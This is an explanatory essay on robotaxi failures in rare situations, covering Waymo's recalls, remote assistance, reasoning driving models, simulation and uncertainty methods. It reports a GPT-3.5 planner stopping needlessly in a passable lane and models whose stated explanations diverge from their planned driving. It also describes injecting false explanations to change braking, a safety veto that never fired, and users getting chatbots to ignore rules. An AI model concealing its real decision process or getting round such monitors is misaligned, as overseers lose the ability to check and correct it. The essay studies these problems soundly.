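Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, which matches the way police records count vehicles. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus, holds up an ambulance or drives along a closed lane adds nothing to the crash rate unless there is also a collision. Many of the fleet's best-known failures in unusual situations involved no collision.

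**School buses.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin, and the company recalled its software over the problem in December 2025. The recall involved a formal notice to the regulator and a software update, so the cars didn't have to go to a workshop. The Austin school district tried to help Waymo train the cars, but WIRED reported in March 2026 that this hadn't worked.

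Tech Brew notes that encounters with school buses are too common to count as edge cases. That holds for human drivers, but under Koopman's definition, a school bus is still an edge case for a car whose training data covered it poorly. Koopman also lists several situations near schools in which a similar red sign calls for different behaviour. A driver must stay stopped for a sign extended from the side of a bus but can ignore one folded back. A crossing guard's paddle means stop when the guard holds it out and usually means nothing when it hangs at the guard's side.

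It is uncertain why the extra training failed. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause, since engineers have to work out which new examples will correct an unwanted behavior in such a system. In a system with separate stages, they could write a rule to stop for an extended arm. The car would still have to detect the arm, so the rule would help only if the fault lay in the car's decision and not in its perception.

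**Flooded roads.** In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on a faster road, according to the federal road safety agency (NHTSA, 2026). The slowing suggests the car had detected something unusual. A person unsure of the water's depth could turn round or wait. But stopping on a fast road is also risky because of the traffic behind, and a planner that weighs that risk against water of unknown depth may well keep the car moving.

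When Waymo filed the recall, it was still developing a permanent remedy. Meanwhile it changed the scope of its operations, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Narrowing the operational design domain is quick, but it only works if the company knows about the water before its cars reach it, and a blocked drain can flood a road within minutes. In late November, Wilkins still listed floodwater among the fleet's recent problems, though some of the floodwater incidents may have happened before the restriction.

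**Closed freeway lanes.** Construction zones give the clearest evidence of whether a repair held. American Bazaar (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway sections six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in San Francisco in May. The software had either failed to detect the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. The second cause is a ranking problem, like those in nuTonomy's rulebooks. If keeping clear of a nearby lorry outranks staying out of a closed lane, the car will enter the lane whenever the two conflict.

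Waymo's safety committee began reviewing six events on 20 April, according to Neowin, so the company knew of the problem before the San Francisco cases. It restricted freeway driving in May. From 16 June, it installed software meant to detect construction zones and keep vehicles out of them, as *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) describes.

Wilkins reports at least eight similar incidents after that repair, between 1 October and 6 November. They involved both the fifth-generation system that Waymo had recalled in June and the newer sixth-generation one. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and Wilkins says that a few days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incursion by three cars to 5 November. If both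 accounts describe the same event, it happened before the update and isn't evidence that the update failed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" and Waymo's reply that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until the company corrects the problems.

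**Police and emergency scenes.** The department's other reason was a car that tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break but still slowing down and staying behind the police. The robotaxi did not recognise the manoeuvre, and apparently did not treat uncertainty as a reason to stay back.

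On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Hand signals are hard for a car because they override the lights and signs it normally obeys. Hogan asks what the car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer.

Robotaxis cause similar difficulties for fire engines and ambulances. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. City agencies and emergency crews were still struggling with these problems in June 2026. A patient can die because an ambulance arrives several minutes late, so robotaxis could cause serious harm of this kind even with a very low crash rate. Nobody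 seems to have measured the size of this harm.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at the affected junctions and stayed there. The company had to take its cars off the road, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

The cars had a suitable rule for dark signals, which was to treat them as four-way stops. But Waymo said that the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant, and that the outage produced so many requests at once that some answers came late. It announced an update that would give the cars information about outages so they could proceed more decisively. Engineers can test a car at a single dark signal, but it is much harder to test hundreds of cars meeting dark signals at once among confused human drivers.

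### One gap in every car

The power cut shows why a fleet's failures differ from those of separate drivers. If each of 4,400 people has a 1% chance of not knowing what to do at a traffic break, about 44 will get it wrong, and the number will rarely fall outside 30 to 60. If 4,400 cars run the same software, and that software has a 1% chance of containing the same gap, the average is still 44, but either all 4,400 cars will get it wrong or none will.

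Gaps in the software also show up faster in a fleet. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so a mistake that happens once per million miles will turn up several times a week. Someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would need 80 years to cover a million miles. A person who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving, whereas one update to shared software can correct every car, though it can also introduce a fault in every car.

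The same logic applies to regulators. Unlike one person's bad driving, a fault in San Francisco's robotaxis is a good reason to doubt those in Miami. California's order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the areas where freeway driving had been allowed as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

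Cars that depend on the same people can also fail together. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute. On average, about 17 assistants are busy, so a staff of 25 can answer nearly everyone at once. Then the power fails, and each car now meets a signal it wants to ask about after every six minutes of driving. The 25 assistants can still answer only 1,500 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes:

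time between answers = 1,000 cars ÷ 1,500 answers per hour = 40 minutes

waiting time = 40 − 6 (driving) − 1 (being helped) = 33 minutes

At any moment, about 850 of the 1,000 cars are stopped. These numbers are invented, but they show how sharply such a system can break down and how little a partial remedy may achieve. If an update halved the number of requests, so that each car drove for 12 minutes between them, about 700 cars would still be stopped. To prevent a queue, the cars would have to drive for about 39 minutes between requests, or the company would need about 143 assistants instead of 25.

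### The people who help

Companies present remote assistance as advice. Waymo says its cars contact a person for more information in certain challenging or uncommon situations but continue to drive themselves. It says remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and has helped the company expand safely. It also says an independent audit found that the programme follows the industry's best practices and that the cars are autonomous by the industry's standards.

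Koopman objects to the idea that the helpers only give optional, "phone a friend" advice. If a car can't determine whether a light is red and a helper wrongly tells it that the light is green, it can't discover the mistake before it enters the junction. Koopman sees a robotaxi service as a hybrid in which a computer does most of the driving and people supply common sense where the computer lacks it. The two accounts agree on the facts, since a helper can have no control over the steering and still give an answer on which someone's life depends. They differ over whether companies should train, test and monitor the helpers as part of the safety system, and Koopman's example is a good reason to do so.

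Waymo's crash rates therefore measure the cars and their human assistants together. The rates aren't misleading for a passenger, who gets both, but they are weaker evidence of what the software could do alone, or of what would happen if the company had fewer assistants for each car.

One of Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance to work is that the car must detect when it needs help, which an overconfident system may fail to do. A car that enters a closed lane because it missed the signs won't request help, so adding more assistants would not prevent that kind of failure.

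The assistant also has to understand the scene. A live picture may not be enough, because it may not show a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier, or something under its wheels. Third, the assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman thinks understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and a company may forbid its assistants to move a car remotely. In the Cruise crash, the assistants connected only after the car had started to pull over. Finally, assistants will make mistakes that the car can't correct, so the company needs training, qualifications and monitoring to keep dangerous ones rare.

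Koopman claims that "in a very real sense" every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions. The claim is hard to refute, because almost any mistake by a car can count as a failure to ask for help in time. But when a child runs out from between parked cars, the car has no time to ask, so better remote assistance would not help. The four conditions are more useful for slower problems, such as a flooded road or a junction under police control, where the car can wait half a minute and a person would usually know what to do.

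They also affect whether the business can be profitable. A company saves money by having each assistant serve many cars, but the power cut showed that staffing for a normal day can leave too few assistants on an abnormal one. Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes.

### Two readings of the record

On the optimistic reading, the long tail has proved manageable. Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles and drivers running red lights, and that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars handled such situations badly. A stronger argument is that the totals include injuries from every cause, so even if unusual situations had caused all 183 of Waymo's injury crashes, its rate would still be less than a fifth of the human rate. The company can also withdraw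 its cars from conditions they can't handle, as it did on freeways.

The opposing view is that good average safety hides an unsolved problem. Koopman counts a dangerous event as a safety failure even when nobody is hurt, and warns that "getting lucky doesn't scale". Waymo's reply about Highway 101 is an example. If three cars enter a construction zone and none hits anything, the true chance of a collision on each entry could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The crash rates also come from surface streets, while the closed lanes and the traffic break were on freeways. Koopman thinks robotaxis will need at least a decade to handle enough edge cases for the public to accept the remaining risk, and may never get there.

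The optimists have the better evidence for the streets and conditions in which Waymo has driven, and a passenger crossing Phoenix has good reason to choose a Waymo over an average driver. It is much less clear that Waymo's record will hold in new conditions, because the statistics treat crashes as independent, and a single event or fault could cause many crashes across a fleet. Waymo's measured advantage is 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles. If an earthquake or a faulty update led 55 of its 4,400 cars, just over 1%, into serious crashes on one day, it would erase that advantage.

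Koopman's original argument emphasised surprises that nobody had seen before. Waymo's recalls instead concerned a few kinds of situation, and at least school buses and closed lanes came back after attempts to fix them. The earlier calculation for the two imaginary fleets assumed that every fix works. If a fix works only with probability q, the number of surprises that remain after N miles becomes

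surprises per mile after testing = K × r × e^(−q × r × N)

If only one fix in three works, each stage of improvement takes three times as many miles as it would if every fix worked. Hawkins (2026) also notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes have not always resolved the problem. A company cannot measure the number of surprises nobody has seen, but it can measure the share of fixes that work by recording how often each problem returns after an update.

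## Reasoning, simulation and asking for help, 2023 to 2026

Waymo's cars kept failing at school buses and closed lanes after attempts to fix these failures. Most people can work out what to do at a lane closure they have never seen, because they understand why cones and road workers are there. Since 2023, researchers have tried to give cars this ability with models that describe a scene in words before acting. Others generate rare scenes in simulators to train cars, or design cars to slow down or ask for help when they have no reliable answer.

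### Traffic cones on a truck

A self-driving car that has learned only to associate traffic cones with roadworks may brake needlessly when a pickup truck carrying cones crosses a junction. Engineers could write a rule to ignore cones on vehicles, but Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Drive Like a Human* that such a rule can make the car fail to brake for cones on the road. They instead used a large language model, whose training text contains a great deal about cones, trucks and cargo.

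The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, could not process images, so it worked from another model's text descriptions of two photographs. For the photograph with all the cones in the truck's bed, its answer was that the scene was harmless and the driver behind should not slow down, because needless braking could endanger other traffic. For the one where some cones also lay on the road, its answer was that the driver should slow down and keep a distance.

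As with the hand-held stop sign, the right action depends on how familiar things are arranged. But two photographs are very little evidence, and much of the task was locating the cones, which the image model had already done. When GPT-3.5 chose manoeuvres in a simple motorway simulator, it passed a little over 60% of the runs. It could also be too cautious. When its car met another in a narrow lane with room to pass, it chose to stop and wait, and it chose differently in similar scenes only after a person had corrected it.

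Newer systems handle images, words and driving in one model, called a vision-language-action model. NVIDIA built its Alpamayo models this way to address the long tail. These models generate a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A separate decoder then uses the images and the explanation to produce the car's path (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, *VLADriveBench*, 2026). In one example from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model reasons correctly about a junction where every driver must stop, and yields to the cars that entered before it.

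### Comparing words with actions

An explanation is useful only if the car acts on it. Wagner and colleagues tested whether it does with KITScenes LongTail, a collection of driving scenes they released in March 2026 and have since used to test newer models. They recorded its 1,000 nine-second scenes over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones, snow, heavy rain and a protest by climate activists. Some are not very unusual, such as night driving, which qualifies because about 88% of the scenes in an older, widely used collection took place by day.

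For each scene, a model receives the car's recent path, an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and one or more camera images. It then explains what it intends to do and plans the car's path for the next five seconds. Wagner and colleagues compare the steering and acceleration in the explanation with those in the planned path, separately for the first three seconds and the last two.

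There are five possible labels for steering, from "left" to "right", and five for acceleration. Simple thresholds turn the planned path into labels. At town speeds, for example, a path that ends less than half a metre to the side of a straight line counts as "straight", and one that ends between 0.5 and 1.5 metres to the left counts as "slightly left". To label the explanation, a small language model converts each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software picks the label whose own list is most similar. Then

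coherence = number of matching labels ÷ 4

The researchers also scored each path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with several reference paths. A path like the expert driver's gets up to 10 points, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction up to 4. A path that leaves the road gets 1, and one that crashes gets 0.

| Model | Score of the planned path | Scenes where all four labels match | Score when the car does what the words say |
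| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 4.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 3.49 |

Even the most consistent model contradicted itself somewhere in half the scenes, partly because all four labels had to match. If each label matched 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in only 41% of scenes. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual labels, and 67% when the software's second choice of label also counted. A minority of its contradictions are therefore near misses, such as "straight" instead of "slightly left".

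For the last column, the researchers used a simple model of a car's motion to carry out the actions described in the explanation. This raised the scores of eight of the ten models, so they concluded that when a model's explanation and actions disagree, the explanation is usually right. For AutoVLA, the stated actions scored higher in 86% of the disagreements that did not end in a tie.

However, the general-purpose models' words may look good mainly because their coordinates are so bad. These models had to write their paths as 25 pairs of coordinates, which is awkward for a language model, and some of the smaller ones copied the car's past path. Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, which have a purpose-built path decoder, were the best planners, and their paths were better than their words. The words also lose detail. When the researchers reduced the expert drivers' own actions to the same labels, the resulting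 paths scored only 5.93.

The scores are also an imperfect guide to driving, because the cars never drove the planned paths and other road users did not react to them. In a separate check, the scores correlated at 0.59 with results from a simulator in which the car did drive, so they account for about a third of the variation in those results.

### Whether the explanation changes the driving

Wagner and colleagues report that reasoning driving models did better on their scenes than conventional ones. The four reasoning models scored between 3.13 and 5.06, and the three conventional models between 2.74 and 3.52. But the written reasoning does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers hid the explanation from Alpamayo 2's path decoder, its score rose from 5.06 to 5.10. Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA also did slightly better without their explanations, while OneVL did slightly worse. Turning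 the two Alpamayo models' explanations into gibberish changed their paths only moderately.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber reached a different result with Alpamayo 1.5. They replaced its explanation with one they had written and left everything else unchanged. On an empty simulated road, a false statement about a car ahead made the model brake, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. A false statement about a pedestrian left it 15 metres behind.

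Differences between the two experiments may explain the conflict. A decoder can ignore gibberish and still respond to a clear false warning. Alpamayo also learned from real camera images, but Uber tested it in CARLA, a simulator whose images look artificial. Nguyen and colleagues think the unfamiliar images made the model see less well and rely more on the text, so they treat their measurements as upper limits.

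If they are right, the text has most influence in unfamiliar scenes, where the car needs it to be accurate. But in Uber's test, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on a simulated suburban road in all four trials, and its explanations included speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced the explanations with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time.

ORION, another model in the Uber study, shows that a model's explanations can match its driving even when their meaning doesn't affect it. ORION's explanations agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did. But when the researchers took one explanation that made the car brake and shuffled its words into nonsense, the car braked just as much. Replacing the text with repeated copies of the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

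Reasoning may help more during training than during driving. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20,000 clips of difficult driving, each 20 seconds long, from the fleet of the driverless-car company Motional. Each clip comes with explanations of the scene and of the driver's decision. Training a model on these explanations improved its planning even when it wrote no explanation while driving. This training apparently teaches the model to identify what matters in a scene.

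Some of the annotations also address the problem of the single recorded answer by rating alternative actions in each scene as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. If the recorded driver steered around a box, braking behind it might also be rated safe. These ratings are judgements, since nobody drove the alternatives. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the ratings, and the people who checked them agreed with about 76% before making corrections. Gemini also had access to the driver's next action when it wrote the explanations, so they are plausible reasons for the action and may not be the driver's own.

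Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, says that Motional selected the clips, about 105 hours' worth, from 10,000 hours of human driving. A model first rated each candidate clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 using the front camera, and people reviewed only those that scored at least 5. A scene whose danger is subtle, such as a hand on a signpost, could easily have scored too low for anyone to review it.

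### Time to think

Writing an explanation also takes time. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* calls the conflict between slow reasoning and the split-second demands of vehicle control unresolved. In *Patronus*, Pal (2026) ran a compressed version of Alpamayo 1.5 on one consumer graphics card and found that each answer took between 8.4 and 24 seconds, with a median of about 11. The path it returned covered only the next 6.4 seconds, so it had usually expired before it arrived. In 11 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 150 metres. Faster hardware would shorten the wait.

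Pal therefore gives the reasoning model, Alpamayo, a smaller role. A conventional planner runs 20 times a second, generates a few candidate paths and discards any that come too close to an obstacle. Alpamayo runs in the background and chooses among the remaining paths. If the car gets stuck, Alpamayo proposes a short escape, which the conventional planner carries out at walking pace.

In about 33 minutes of simulated driving, the car followed the default path 91% of the time and spent 23% of the time waiting for an escape plan. The system was an early prototype built by one researcher, and it had perfect information about nearby objects. It still shows that a fast planner can keep a slow reasoner from causing a crash, even when the reasoner finishes too late to help. Slow reasoning might be more useful for a lane closure several hundred metres ahead than for a child who has just run into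 the road.

### Generating rare scenes

A car has less to work out on the road if it has already practised a similar scene. In February 2026, Waymo adopted a simulator for such practice, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video. A world model predicts the next sensor readings from the earlier ones and the car's actions. If the car turns left, the model generates the view to the left, even though no camera recorded it.

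Waymo's version generates laser-sensor data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it by changing the car's own actions, rearranging the road and the other vehicles, or describing the conditions in words. They can also start from an ordinary dashcam video. Waymo has used the system to simulate a tornado, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and an encounter with an elephant.

Someone thought of the elephant, which is unlikely to be in Waymo's driving logs. But a model trained on huge amounts of video may have learned about things that no Waymo engineer would think to request, such as carnival floats, collapsing scaffolding and escaped horses. Engineers can also let software combine features at random, which can produce a scene that no person wrote down. A simulator could have produced a kangaroo before the test car in Australia encountered one.

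However, a generated picture can be convincing but wrong. A simulated kangaroo that slid along the road instead of hopping would not have exposed the test car's fault. A model whose training data rarely included wet concrete may show a car driving smoothly across it. Such errors are most likely in rare scenes, where the generator had few examples to learn from.

A generated scene also comes without a correct answer. A simulator can easily detect and penalise collisions, so a car can learn in simulation to avoid an elephant. But detecting collisions is not enough to determine that the car should have waited for a road worker to turn a sign. That judgement has to come from a person or from another model, which has its own gaps.

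Simulation could still help a great deal. The fleet in the earlier example faced a million kinds of surprise and met one every 1,000 miles. If a simulator could reproduce 99% of those kinds well enough for engineers to fix them, the fleet would meet a surprise only every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would still meet 40 surprises a week.

A company can estimate the 99% from what its cars encounter on the road, although nobody can measure it inside the simulator. Each time the fleet meets a new kind of surprise, engineers can check whether the simulator had already generated something similar. If it had done so for 60 of the last 100, it covers roughly 60% of what remains. No such figure is public for the Waymo World Model. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes from April to November 2026, after the company had adopted the simulator. A closed lane is easy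 to anticipate, so the difficulty in that case was probably making the cars respond correctly.

Some developers build the generator into the driving model. *UniUGP* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, trains one system to explain a scene, plan a path and generate a video of what happens next. This lets it learn from unannotated driving videos. The car can switch off video generation on the road to save computing power.

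### When to stop

Some surprises will get past both reasoning and practice, so a car also needs a rule for when not to trust its own answer. The standard one compares two costs:

answer only if (chance of error × cost of an error) < cost of stopping

Suppose a car detects something flat in its lane that is probably a plastic sheet but might be a hole. Stopping does 2 units of harm on average, counting the delay and the small chance of being hit from behind. Driving into a hole does 1,000. The car should continue only if the chance of a hole is below 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%. If it calculates a chance of 0.1%, continuing has an expected harm of 1, so it drives on.

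The rule depends on the 0.1% estimate being accurate. If 5% of the unfamiliar scenes for which the car calculates 0.1% contain holes, the average loss from continuing is 50, which is 25 times the loss from stopping.

Neural networks are prone to this kind of overconfidence because training shapes their scores only for inputs close to the training data. Suppose a classifier separates lorries from cars by length, and the lorry score exceeds the car score by 1 for an object of typical lorry length. Softmax converts that difference into a 73% probability that the object is a lorry. If the difference grows in proportion to length, an object ten times as long has a difference of 10 and a lorry probability of 99.995%. That object might be a fallen crane, but the classifier gives it a higher lorry probability than a typical lorry because it is much longer than anything in the training data.

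The harm from stopping also varies, since a stationary car on a fast road may cause a serious crash. If stopping there does 100 units of harm instead of 2, the car should continue unless the chance of a hole is above 10%. A car with one fixed threshold would therefore stop too often on motorways or too rarely on quiet streets. Stopping everywhere would not solve the problem either. Pal counts a car that freezes in place as a failure, although a less conspicuous one than a collision.

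Slowing down is often better than either choice. Suppose it carries a penalty of 0.5 units and lets the car identify the object nine times out of ten, after which the car can safely continue or steer around it. Otherwise it stops. The average penalty is 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, well below the 2 units for stopping at once. Asking a remote assistant works much the same way, if the car has time to wait for the reply.

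### Returning several answers

A single-answer system reports only its top label, which leaves out how uncertain the prediction is. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of labels instead, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

Engineers first set aside examples that the classifier did not train on. For each one, they calculate how badly the classifier did:

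error score = 1 − probability given to the correct label

With 999 such examples and a target of 99%, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as the limit. For a new image, the system returns every label whose error score is within the limit. If the limit is 0.85, it returns every label with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee comes from ranking the error scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

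A planner can use the set directly. If the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the car should give way to either, it can do so without deciding which label is correct. If the right action depends on the label, the car can slow down or ask for help.

This method fails on the earlier picture of a mattress. The classifier gave car 63%, pedestrian 23% and cyclist 14%, so the set would contain car and pedestrian. It could not contain the correct label because mattress was not one of the classifier's options. If the 999 examples contained nothing like a mattress, the picture does not come from the same source as they do. Its error score is then no longer equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so the guarantee no longer holds.

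Even on familiar roads, the guarantee holds only on average. Difficult and unusual scenes made up about 0.03% of the miles in Waymo's logs. If they made up the same share of images, the set could miss the right label in every unusual scene and use only 0.03 percentage points of the 1% miss rate that the target allows.

Engineers could apply the method separately to each kind of rare scene, but they would need enough examples of each. With n examples, the highest rate that the method can guarantee without returning every label is

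n ÷ (n + 1)

A 99% guarantee for hand-held stop signs therefore takes at least 99 examples. Five examples allow a guarantee of at most 83%, and one allows at most 50%. Some versions of the method restore the average over time by adjusting the limit after each mistake, so the car must make mistakes before the method can correct the limit.

### Common sense and knowing when to doubt it

AI systems that lack common sense need a different remedy from those that have it but use it badly. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, revisit a safety problem from 2016. A cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put stray mobile phones aside. Researchers expected that specifying all such distinctions in the robot's goals would be very hard. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model already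 encodes the fact that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone, so a designer can just tell it to behave as a human cleaner would.

In their view, current systems fail for other reasons. A model may stop playing its intended role, as when a user gets a chatbot to ignore its rules. Or it may lack information that a person in its position would have. Chatbots often aren't told who is using them, or whether the setting is a comedy club or a classroom. They recommend supplying more of this context with the request, which they think matters more than retraining the model.

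The KITScenes results partly support them. GPT-5.6 Luna had no specialised driving training and received only the front camera's image, yet it scored 4.05, above all three conventional driving models. This is hard to explain unless the model has some useful general knowledge. Missing context may also account for some of its failures, since a front camera doesn't show a car approaching from behind. Giving the general-purpose models all six camera views would test whether it does.

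Other failures do not fit this account. Several models described a sensible action and then planned a different one, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in their plans. In Uber's simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 invented animals and speed bumps on an empty road, and more context would not obviously help with that. The reasoning models typically scored about 4, which is well below an ordinary human driver and is the score for a path that is safe but ignores the instruction.

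Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, put more weight on a system's ability to monitor itself. They describe a leading cardiologist who recognises the limits of her expertise and consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. They argue that AI systems are particularly bad at this skill, which psychologists call metacognition, and that improving it would make the systems more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. A system might, for example, pause whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, or have a separate model check its reasoning for contradictions.

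A monitor of this kind might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian. However, Johnson and colleagues argue for such a monitor but report no experiment, and recent results show that a more general one would be difficult to build.

A confidence threshold fails when the system is confident and wrong, as with the fallen crane. Checking for contradictions between a system's words and its path is also unreliable. If a car running Alpamayo 2 had slowed down at every such contradiction, it would have slowed in 86% of the KITScenes scenes, often when the path was better than the words. ORION would have passed the same check much more often, although the meaning of its words had no effect on its driving.

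A monitor can also fail for mundane reasons. Pal's system included a veto to block any risky request that its physical calculations did not support. The veto never triggered in 36 simulated drives because the software had converted every request into one of the approved paths before the veto could check it.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest a bias towards inaction when an action might cause harm, but note that the system would have to regulate this bias. This bias suits a chatbot that has received a questionable request, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't default to inaction, since both stopping and continuing can hurt someone.

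Monitors may work better if they use evidence that does not depend on the model's interpretation. In San Francisco, a simple check of wheel speeds stopped Cruise's car while its software was still wrong about where the pedestrian was.
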